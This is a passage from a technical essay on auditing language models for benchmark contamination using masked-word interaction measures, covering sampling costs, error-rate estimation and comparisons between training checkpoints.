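When a model writes out long reasoning before it answers, it is unclear which output to measure. If the auditor keeps the written reasoning fixed and masks words in the original question, the final answer may hardly change, because the reasoning already contains it. The interactions would then mostly show how the model copies its conclusion. If the auditor scores the first word of the reasoning instead, the interactions may have little to do with how the model reaches its answer.

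Alternatively, the model could reason again for every masked version. Mythos Preview used an average of 226,000 tokens per BrowseComp task, so one attempt at all 1,024 versions of a single question would take about 231 million tokens. Each version would also need more than one attempt, because the model can reason differently each time.

The same sampling problem arises when a company doesn't provide its model's output probabilities. An outside auditor could ask the model each masked question 100 times and count how often it gives the original answer. If the true rate is 50%, this estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The error grows with the order of the interaction. A tenth-order interaction combines estimates from 1,024 masked questions, so its standard error would be 32 times as large, or 160 percentage points. That is too large for a usable measurement, even after 102,400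 responses. Low-order interactions would be easier to estimate, but the hypothesis links memorization to high-order ones.

Outsiders can't change the model's internal representation of a word, so they would also have to mask words with a placeholder in the text. By contrast, altered questions and OpenAI's recitation test need only ordinary text responses. The model's developer doesn't have these access problems, but it can also search its own training data, as Anthropic did for CharXiv.

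### Comparing models or checkpoints

An audit that makes many mistakes about single answers could still estimate how much recall there is in total. Suppose it flags a fraction f of all answers, and its detection and false-alarm rates are d and a. The estimated fraction of recalled answers is

(f − a) / (d − a).

In the example with 1,000 answers, this is (0.32 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.20, the true share. The margin of error is about five percentage points if the two rates are accurate. So the audit can estimate that about 200 answers came from recall, but it can't reliably identify them.

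But the rates can differ between models. If a new model's false-alarm rate rose from 20% to 25% and the auditor didn't notice, the estimated share of recalled answers would rise from 20% to about 27% even if the true share stayed the same. Comparing two checkpoints (saved stages of training) of the same model is therefore safer than comparing two unrelated models. The auditor could measure the signal on the same questions before and after a suspect stage of training, then compare the change on the suspected questions with the change on unseen ones.

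For example, the average order might rise from 2.0 to 2.6 on suspected questions and from 2.0 to 2.5 on unseen ones. The rise of 0.5 that both groups share would be unrelated to which questions had leaked, so only the extra 0.1 on suspected questions could be evidence of recall. This design keeps each question's difficulty constant, so it is more plausible than judging single answers against a fixed threshold.

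Research on loss curvature gives a similar reason to judge checkpoints rather than individual examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured curvature in image-generating models. Curvature on validation data separated from curvature on training data at the training step when a model began to memorize. But the curvature at an individual image didn't show how often the model copied it.

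A checkpoint comparison won't work if the questions leaked throughout pretraining, because there may be no clean version of the model to compare against. It could also miss contamination that improves performance on the unseen questions, as in Wang and colleagues' second experiment. And a change in interactions wouldn't show how many points the leak added to the model's score, which well-matched altered questions can estimate directly.

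An interaction audit would therefore be most useful for a benchmark like MMMU-Pro, whose questions are hard to alter. The benchmark's developers couldn't use altered questions to confirm the audit's result, so they would first need to measure its error rates on similar material that they had deliberately trained a model on.
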